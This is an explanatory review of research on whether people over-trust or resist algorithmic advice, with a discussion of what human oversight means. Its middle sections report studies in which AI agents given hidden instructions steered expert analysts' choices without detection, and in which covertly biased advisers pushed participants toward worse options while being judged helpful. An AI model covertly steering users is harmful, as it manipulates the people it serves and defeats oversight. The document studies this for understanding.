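# Whether people defer to algorithmic recommendations, and what human oversight means in decision support

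## What decision support is and how deference is measured

In decision support, a computer system provides information or recommendations, and a person or group formally decides. Suppose a research funder has 100 applications and enough money for 20. An AI system scores and ranks them all, with a short reason for each, and five scientists then meet for a day and vote. No grant is awarded without their vote, but they will probably spend most of the day on applications near the cut-off, and a person may never read the application ranked 90th. Judges who use risk scores and doctors who use marked-up scans are in much the same position. The system giving advice is now often a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary prose.

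Researchers disagree about whether people follow algorithmic advice too readily or resist it when they should take it. They also disagree about whether giving a human the final say protects anyone from the system's mistakes. Both answers depend on exactly what the human does and how researchers measure "following", and people often use the same words to mean different things.

### Advice, automation and the loop

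An automated decision takes effect without anyone acting on it, as when an application scores below a threshold and a rejection letter goes out. In decision support, somebody still has to act. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, keeps this distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) but warns against relying on it too heavily. Before the panel sees the system's list, the system has already selected which data matter and drawn inferences from them, so the list reflects many small choices that no panel member made. If the panel then accepts the list mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even though the panel votes. EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner (2019), and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system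 as though it were acting alone. The panel has formal authority (the right to decide) by definition, but how much real authority (effective control over what is decided) it keeps has to be investigated.

Human oversight is the general name for arrangements by which people can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does. The usual vocabulary for it places the person somewhere around a "loop". Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the common three-way version:

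- **In the loop:** a person approves each decision. The funder's panel votes on every application before any letter leaves the building. Control is tight but slow, and under a heavy caseload it tends to decay into rubber-stamping.
- **On the loop:** a person monitors and steps in on exceptions. The system rejects the bottom thirty applications after ten days unless a programme officer stops it. This is quicker, and it depends on the officer staying alert.
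- **Over the loop:** a person sets the aims and reviews results in bulk. The funder's board fixes the scoring criteria and once a year looks at who got money. This scales well, but the board learns of harm to an individual applicant late.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approving a decision differs in kind from monitoring one. They offer a good test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no decision can be made without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs to its end unless they intervene. An older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the human has a limited time to veto", which makes the difference look like one of degree. But if the programme officer is on holiday, an applicant gets no decision under the first arrangement, while under the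 second the computer's decision takes effect once the time to veto runs out.

Baum and Laux divide the switch role by timing. Two of their categories, periodic review after decisions have taken effect and limits that people set in advance and can later revise, cover most of what "over the loop" means, though they do not use that term. Others use "human-in-command" for something similar. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) attributes that phrase to EU guidance from 2019 and explains it as keeping humans the ultimate authority over a system. One organisation can have people in several positions at once. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a single AI output while a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups.

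"In the loop" also has several origins, which explains some of the confusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses serve as training material. Someone who labels pictures for a model is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense but oversees nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and object to the metaphor itself, because it implies safety while hiding what the human does and what their presence achieves. That seems right about much of the phrase's use in practice. As Baum and Laux point out, a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but provides no oversight, whereas a prepared and attentive person on the loop may provide it.

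### The advice-taking experiment

To measure whether advice changes people's answers, researchers need to know their answers beforehand. In the standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, a participant (the "judge") gives a first answer, sees advice from a person or an algorithm, and then gives a final answer. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced the design to study advice between humans. It works for algorithmic advice with little change. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, showed participants a field of blue and orange pixels and asked for the proportion of each colour. Participants marked an estimate on a slider, saw a bot's estimate on a second slider, and answered again.

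When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between first estimate and advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a panel member first thinks a project needs €100,000, the system recommends €140,000, and the member settles on €120,000. The member has moved €20,000 out of a possible €40,000, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the member stayed at €100,000 and 1 if the member moved to €140,000.

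The formula gives no weight when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are very close, small changes can produce extreme weights. For example, a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 106 give a weight of 3. In one of its analyses, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops rounds where the gap is under five units, then sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. As a result, a participant who moves away from the advice looks the same as one who ignores it.

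People can respond to advice differently and still have the same average weight. One person might move 30% of the way towards every recommendation, while another might ignore seven in ten and fully adopt the other three. Both have a mean weight of 0.3, but the consequences are quite different if the three adopted recommendations are the bad ones. Love and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole distribution of weights.

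The bigger limitation is that the weight of advice doesn't take the correct answer into account. The panel member who moved from 100 to 120 on advice of 140 has a weight of 0.5 whatever the project needs. If it needs 120, the member's new estimate is exactly right. If it needs 100, the member gave up the right answer. If it needs 150, the member's error fell from 50 to 30, but adopting the advice outright would have reduced it to 10. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues criticize several popular measures for the same reason: they record that a person changed their mind but not whether the change was an improvement.

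Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, treat 0.5 as the rational weight because averaging independent, well-meant estimates usually brings the result closer to the truth. This benchmark fits only when the adviser is about as good as the person receiving the advice. The sensible weight approaches 1 for a much better adviser and 0 for a hopeless one, so someone who gives a system's advice a weight of 0.4 might be relying on it too little or too much, depending on the system.

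None of this measures trust, which is an attitude. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "reliance" only for behaviour, meaning whether someone adheres to a recommendation or overrides it. An official who thinks little of a risk score may still follow it when they are in a hurry to finish work.

### Yes-or-no decisions and the arithmetic of review

Many recommendations are yes-or-no judgements rather than numbers, such as whether an application is eligible. A reviewer can make two kinds of error with such advice. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the system marks an eligible application ineligible and the reviewer rejects it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when it doesn't flag a duplicated budget and so nobody checks. Both are forms of automation bias, the habit of giving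 automated output too much weight. Omissions are harder to study with the three-stage experiment because the reviewer has no advice to move towards.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance is the expected result of algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, which counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for wrong advice. If a person and the system make the same mistake independently, the person has accepted wrong advice, but the advice did not change their answer. A study that reports only how often people end up agreeing with the system therefore cannot distinguish influence from independent agreement.

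The stricter test needs a first judgement, and outside the laboratory there often isn't one. The funder's panel, for example, gets the applications and the ranking together. Schoeffer and colleagues call this the concurrent design. In the sequential design, people give an answer before they see the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the concurrent design partly because it resembles ordinary work and partly because people can become anchored to an answer they have already given. The concurrent design also simplifies record-keeping.

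For example, a reviewer might check 100 eligibility recommendations, of which 80 are right, and accept 70 of the right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Recommendation wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The final decision is correct when the reviewer accepts a right recommendation (70 cases) or rejects a wrong one (6 cases), which makes 76 correct decisions. The system alone would have made 80, so the review lowered accuracy. The reviewer over-relied on the system in 14 cases by accepting wrong recommendations and under-relied on it in 10 by rejecting right ones, so the same person can defer both too much and too little in one batch.

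The general rule follows from two identities in Schoeffer and colleagues. The system's accuracy is the right recommendations accepted plus the right ones rejected, here 70 + 10. Final accuracy is the right recommendations accepted plus the wrong ones rejected, here 70 + 6. Subtract the first sum from the second and the 70 drops out:

change in accuracy = errors caught − good recommendations rejected

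Here that is 6 − 10 = −4. Human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer catches more errors than they reject good recommendations. (With more than two options an error counts as caught only if the reviewer also finds the right answer.)

Someone who accepted 84% of recommendations at random would be right about 70 times in 100 on average, so this reviewer's score of 76 reflects some skill at telling good advice from bad, but not enough to match the system's own accuracy. Improving on a system by overriding it gets harder as the system gets more accurate. If the system is 80% accurate, a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors breaks even by wrongly rejecting 6 of its 80 good recommendations, or 7.5%. If the system is 95% accurate, the same catch rate corrects only 1.5 errors per 100 cases, so the reviewer must wrongly reject fewer than about one in sixty good recommendations to improve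 accuracy.

The rule compares the reviewed system only with the system alone, which isn't enough to conclude that the funder should remove the reviewer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also compares it with the human alone and with the best result obtainable by combining the information each has. If the reviewer would have got 70 right without the system, then 76 is better than unaided review but worse than full automation. Which comparison matters depends on what the funder would otherwise do.

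The rule also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose all six caught errors would have excluded eligible applicants, and all ten bad overrides let in ineligible applications that the panel would later discard in a few minutes. Most people would want that review to continue even though it lowers accuracy.

### When there is no correct answer, and when a group decides

Eligibility has a correct answer, at least when the rules are clear, but merit mostly does not. Whether a safe project on crop disease deserves money ahead of a speculative one in pure mathematics depends on what one thinks research funding is for. Bailey and colleagues make this distinction between objective estimates, such as the number of coins in a jar, and subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service. They note that there are theoretical reasons to expect people to be more open to advice on either kind. When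 a question is purely a matter of opinion, other people's opinions may seem the only available standard, but advice cannot make anyone more accurate about a matter of taste.

This severely limits what can be measured. One can still compute a weight of advice for a merit score and count how often a panel departs from the ranking. But over-reliance and under-reliance both presuppose that the advice was right or wrong, so they can't be measured here, and the rule about errors caught can't be applied. Other questions are needed, such as whether the panel would endorse the grounds of the recommendation if it saw them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which concerns personal and moral advice, distinguishes an adviser that recommends what a person would have chosen from one that reasons from the same values. An adviser can do one without the other. For example, a system might put the crop project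 first because it will attract press coverage, and a panel that cares about hunger might approve the ranking without noticing this reason.

Real decisions usually mix questions of fact with judgements of merit. When a funder judges the merit of an application, whether the applicant has access to the right laboratory is a question of fact, so the accuracy rule applies to that part. But even the facts can be unavailable, because the funder learns how its chosen projects turned out but never what the rejected ones would have produced.

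The standard experiment largely leaves out groups. Bailey and colleagues excluded group and two-person decisions from their meta-analysis, so its estimates describe individuals answering alone. A shared recommendation can also change how a group decides. If the panel of five privately score an application 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the system recommends 80, and everyone moves halfway, the scores become 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Each individual response looks moderate, but the distance between the highest and lowest score has halved. If funding requires a score of at least 65 from a majority, support has gone from two members to four without anyone giving anyone else a reason. Deliberation, the exchange of reasons among people before they decide together, often starts from the kind of disagreement that the recommendation has just reduced. The panel has also lost some of the independence that makes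 averaging several people's estimates worthwhile, since an error in the system's score now affects nearly all of theirs.

A weight of advice calculated for the whole panel would miss most of this. The mean score rose from 60 to 70 against advice of 80, which gives 0.5, but the result would be the same if three members had kept their scores and the two lowest scorers had both gone up to 70. A panel's vote also doesn't settle whose values the ranking should express. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) objects that talk of a human in the loop suggests the problem of regulation is solved once an expert, or a group of experts, is in place. Five scientists can check a ranking against their own idea of good research, but the taxpayers who fund the grants and the patients who hope for treatments are not on the panel and may have other ideas.

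## The case that people defer too much

The view that people defer too much to automated advice comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Computers on airliners had begun to monitor the engines, manage the route and diagnose faults for the crew. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wanted to know what crews did when the computer was wrong. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and showed them an engine fire message that no other instrument confirmed. Almost all the pilots who got the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

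A year later, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without such a system in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated mission with accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, students took that action in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it.

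Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gave what became the standard explanation for excessive deference. People with several tasks shift their attention to whatever seems to need it, so they check a system less when it has been working well. Accepting a recommendation also takes almost no effort compared with checking it, and people tend to think the computer's analysis is better than their own. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices.

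Even sensible people can defer too much when checking takes effort. If the funder's eligibility checker is right 95 times in 100 and checking each result takes a reviewer ten minutes, finding the five errors takes nearly seventeen hours. Most people would start skimming well before the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

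The cockpit studies are old, and the systems they tested displayed a message without giving reasons for it. A language model can give reasons, answer objections and do most of the analysis behind a decision. People's deference could become better informed because they can examine the reasons, but they could also defer more because the reasons are persuasive.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about how experts work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. The assumption is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Two of them work at Anthropic, which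 makes the agent they used, and the third was in its fellows programme.

Fifty professional analysts received data from a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, about 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for a paid advice service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or close it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity.

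Each analyst therefore had to make four choices to reach an estimate, and a competent person could defend either option each time. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the option the agent favoured.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
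| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time | Compare levels, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms only | The full membership | 81% |

A separate coin flip for each analyst and each choice decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice and make the strongest case the data allowed. The agent could not lie, falsify data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly went against its view. A fifth coin flip set its view on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study.

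A coin flip set the agent's preference, so its influence can be distinguished from independent agreement. If the agent had no influence, analysts would match its preference about half the time. They matched it 86% of the time.

Herdagdelen and colleagues also report the result as a "flip rate", which is the share of analysts who choose an option when the agent favours it, minus the share who choose the same option when the agent favours the alternative. With 86% agreement in both directions, that is:

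flip rate = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points. If no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined the analyst's choice in about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and the agent favoured that choice about half the time.

Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to overturn. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases, however, an analyst stated a preference first. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of those analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan before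 involving the agent. The agent wrote the code and then argued for a different approach on two of the four points, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation" [sic].

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. This is weak evidence that expertise gives no protection, because a study with only 50 participants could easily miss a moderate difference, such as one between junior and senior analysts. The finding does suggest that the effect didn't come from a few beginners.

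The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and much less certain. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the agent's preference made no difference. By then each analyst had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less to argue about.

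However, the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, each of which could move it by several percentage points. In an additional analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted whether an analyst would recommend extending or closing the service from the four coin flips alone. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can apparently have a large influence on the final decision without ever mentioning it, through steps that look like technical preliminaries.

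### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained their choices in a questionnaire, without access to their conversation with the agent. They correctly remembered most of their decisions. While 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Average confidence in their conclusions was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

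These figures don't show that the agent planted ideas in people's minds, although some coverage presents them as proof. The questionnaire asked why the analyst had chosen one option over the other. Someone who accepts a sound argument for weighting farms by production and later repeats it is giving their actual reason, and wouldn't normally add where they heard it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

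The answers show that analysts' own accounts are an unreliable measure of how much the agent influenced their analysis. A manager reading these reports would have seen a confident analyst giving sensible reasons, usually without mentioning AI. Turner likewise concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI is an unreliable way to find out.

The problem also occurs without computers. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The false prices swayed the agents' valuations as strongly as the students', although the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

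### Errors that reviewers could have caught

Neither option in the cooperative study was wrong, so the study could not test whether people accept errors. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests this with a grading experiment. The researchers showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and asked them to revise the mark. They told some teachers that the mark came from a human and others that it came from an AI, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

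Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that 1,339 working teachers in Greece each saw an exercise in their own subject. The suggested mark was 5 in both the harsh and the lenient version. In the harsh version, the student had answered four of five questions correctly, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, the student had answered one correctly, so the fair mark was 2. Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's revised mark and the fair one.

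For harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger when the marks were labelled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference. So teachers let errors stand more often under an AI label when those errors hurt students. This was not because the teachers were enthusiastic about AI, as Dolan (2026) notes in the title of *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

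The 22% is a relative figure, so its size in marks depends on how far teachers corrected the harsh mark. If teachers who saw a colleague's harsh mark raised it on average from 5 to 7, the remaining gap to 8 would be 1 mark. Under the AI label it would be 1.22, for an average revised mark of about 6.8. A teacher who leaves the 5 alone has a gap of 3, so unless teachers on average lowered the harsh mark further, the gap was at most 3 under the AI label and at most 3 ÷ 1.22, or about 2.5, under the human label. The AI label therefore lowered the average revised mark by at most about half a mark out of ten. That is a modest effect for one exercise, but a school system that marked everything this way would repeat it many thousands of times, always in the same direction.

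One possible reason the label mattered for harsh marks but not lenient ones is that teachers hesitate to lower a student's mark whoever gave it, so the label would make little difference when a mark is lenient. Another is that teachers see a strict mark as impartial when it comes from a machine but put it down to a bad mood when it comes from a colleague. Comparing the labels can't show which explanation is right.

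NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial that gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, and whether to follow its advice. One group was offered error-free suggestions, and the other was offered suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores.

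*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained errors. The doctors had training, professional knowledge and no obligation to use the system, so the result suggests that these three things are not enough to prevent people from deferring too much.

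Still, the group given flawed advice may have scored lower either because the advice led doctors to abandon correct diagnoses or because they missed out on good advice. A doctor who could not have solved a case alone might get it right with good advice and wrong with bad advice, which would lower the flawed group's score even though the doctor had no correct diagnosis to abandon. To tell these explanations apart, the trial would have needed a third group with no AI, or a diagnosis from each doctor before the advice arrived.

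In an experiment that Sabour, Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, misleading AI advisers caused large shifts in people's preferences towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. Participants gave their preferences before and after talking to an AI adviser, which was either neutral or had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The hidden aim raised the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. More than three-quarters of participants still called the misleading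 advisers helpful.

Participants in this experiment did have an initial view, and they moved away from the better answer. But the advisers were designed to mislead, and the participants were choosing products and coping strategies, where the researchers' design determined which options counted as worse. The experiment is good evidence that people often fail to notice a biased adviser, but weaker evidence about officials using ordinary systems that make mistakes but are not designed to mislead.

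### Whether deferring was a mistake

The best reply to the cooperative study is that the analysts did nothing wrong, because both options were defensible at every step. If an analyst has no strong view about how to weight farms and hears a good argument for one method, adopting it is reasonable and saves time. This wasn't over-reliance either, because the advice wasn't wrong. Without an agent, the estimate would have depended on the analyst's own habits, which can be just as arbitrary. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

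This reply succeeds against the claim that 86% of the decisions were errors, or that 72% were, but it is less convincing about the final recommendation. The board can extend the service or close it. If four coin flips largely predict which one the analyst recommends, the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the board ought to know that. An analyst who doesn't say so can be at fault even if every individual choice was fine. Analysts meet the standard here if they know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives, even if their answer is wrong. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and the participants often didn't ask.

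Some of the choices also depended partly on what the cooperative is for, and the board would probably have wanted to make those itself. Weighting every farm equally measures what the service does for a typical member, while weighting by production makes the result depend mostly on the largest farms. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost favour different kinds of farmer. Without an agent, the analyst might still not have consulted the board, but would at least have had to notice that there was a choice.

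A second objection is that Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to argue for one side, so the 86% measures how well an honest advocate persuades people. An agent without such instructions might set out both options and let the analyst choose. People might follow that agent less, but the study doesn't show how often they would. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it still favored particular options, making the same five choices in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

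That consistency matters when many people use the same agent. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible combinations. If analysts working alone split evenly and independently on each choice, about 6% of them would land on any given combination. If 86% follow the same agent on each choice, the share that lands on the agent's combination is:

0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.55

More than half of the analysts would then produce the same analysis. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that people follow an uninstructed agent as readily as they followed the advocate, but even 70% agreement on each choice would lead about 24% of analysts to the same combination of choices. A reader who saw ten such studies reach the same conclusion could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers warn of such false consensus, according to IT之家. Silberzahn's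 teams also made arbitrary choices, but they disagreed, so anyone comparing their results could see that the answer depended on the method.

A smaller problem is that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, about a third of the total. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration hardly threatens the main finding, because a coin flip set the agent's preferences and no plausible choice of method would turn a true effect near zero into 72 points. It gives more reason to doubt the borderline results, such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation. The prediction of 82% of recommendations was exploratory, so someone should repeat it on new data before anyone relies on the exact figure. The study also used one task with synthetic data, and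 its participants knew the methods but were new to farming. People with ten years' experience in agricultural economics might have deferred to the agent less often.

The grading and medical experiments don't have the problem of two defensible options, but they relied heavily on wrong recommendations. Every suggested mark that Goulas and colleagues showed was wrong, and so was the advice in half of the flawed group's medical cases. A test made up of wrong recommendations measures how many errors people catch, but not how many good recommendations they would reject. A teacher who trusts an accurate grading system would do badly on such a test despite doing well in ordinary work, while one who distrusts every mark would score very well but might go on to change correct marks to wrong ones.

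For this reason, none of these studies establishes that people defer more than they should overall. The grading study establishes only that teachers corrected the same wrong mark less often when it had an AI label, even though they had the student's answers in front of them and the sum was easy. Expecting a machine to add correctly is usually sensible, and it is a reason to skip the check, but checking was the teachers' task here.

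新智元 reports that another 11 analysts chose to do the cooperative task without AI. Blind reviewers found serious flaws in the methods or code of six of their 11 analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because the group working without AI was small and self-selected, the agent may not account for all of the difference. Even so, analysts who hand over most of their judgement calls can make fewer serious errors, so it would be odd to tell the cooperative's board, based on these results, to insist on unaided analysts.

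Delegating more work to AI doesn't always reduce errors, though. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and as a result they finished less of the test, so an employer who counted completed tasks would have ranked some of the most careful people near the bottom.

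## The case that people resist good advice

The view that people ignore good advice from a formula is older than research on automation bias. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical predictions about people, in which an expert considers the information and forms a judgement, with statistical predictions, in which a fixed formula combines the information. He reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. In 2000, Grove and colleagues found that algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average across 136 studies of health and behaviour.

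Many professionals went on trusting their own judgement anyway. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) note that earlier writers had offered many explanations for this but had little experimental evidence. Some thought that people want perfect forecasts, and others that people find formulas dehumanising or believe they can't learn. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

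### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In the first of the five experiments, 361 participants acted as admissions officers for a business school. Their task was to use real applicants' test scores, essay ratings and work experience to predict how each student had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned how the students had actually ranked, another saw the model's 15 predictions and the results, a third did both, and the fourth went straight to the next stage. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

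Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 by using their own. But in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five experiments, the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though its errors were smaller on average for 83% of them. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly discourage people from choosing their own predictions.

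The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions, so pride alone doesn't explain it. It appeared again when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about six right. Declining to bet on the model is harder to defend for people who still considered it more likely than themselves to be exactly right. Among them, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not, a real but modest difference.

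Participants in the experiments also had to use the model for all ten applicants or for none, so someone who wanted to depart from it on just two unusual applicants had to give it up entirely. In the terms of advice-taking experiments, participants could give the model's advice a weight of only 0 or 1.

### A small power to adjust

The same researchers relaxed this restriction in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

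A later experiment with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The model's predictions are typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so adjusting them by two makes almost no difference, and people who were allowed to do this moved them by only 1.3 on average. They still used the model far more often than people who couldn't change anything, and their final predictions were more accurate as a result. In the airline task, people who could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount also chose the model more often than those who could change nothing, but they did no better overall because some of their changes were large and made the forecasts worse.

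One explanation, from the psychology magazine In-Mind's article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, is that people responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute something to it, and a small adjustment satisfies that need with little effort.

Letting people make small adjustments is useful for anyone who has a good algorithm that people won't use, but it could also make people more willing to use a bad one. If the research funder let its panel move each application's score by up to two points out of 100, the panel might feel more in control and accept the system's ranking more willingly, but it still couldn't rescue an application that the system had badly misjudged.

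The same caution applies to other remedies. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe's *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of an untreated group to about the 59th percentile. Changes to the setting worked best, at 0.55 standard deviations. These included telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither helps people tell a good recommendation from a bad one, so both could easily increase over-reliance where the algorithm is poor.

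### Fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised 2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, let people use an AI's advice however they liked and measured whether they gave it enough weight. They paid 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw the AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, along with a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o, which was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024 and had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

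Calibration makes it easy to work out how well a person would do by copying the AI. Someone who answers "true" whenever the estimate is 80% will be right 80% of the time, and so will someone who answers "false" whenever it is 20%. For an estimate x:

accuracy from copying the AI = the larger of x and 1 − x

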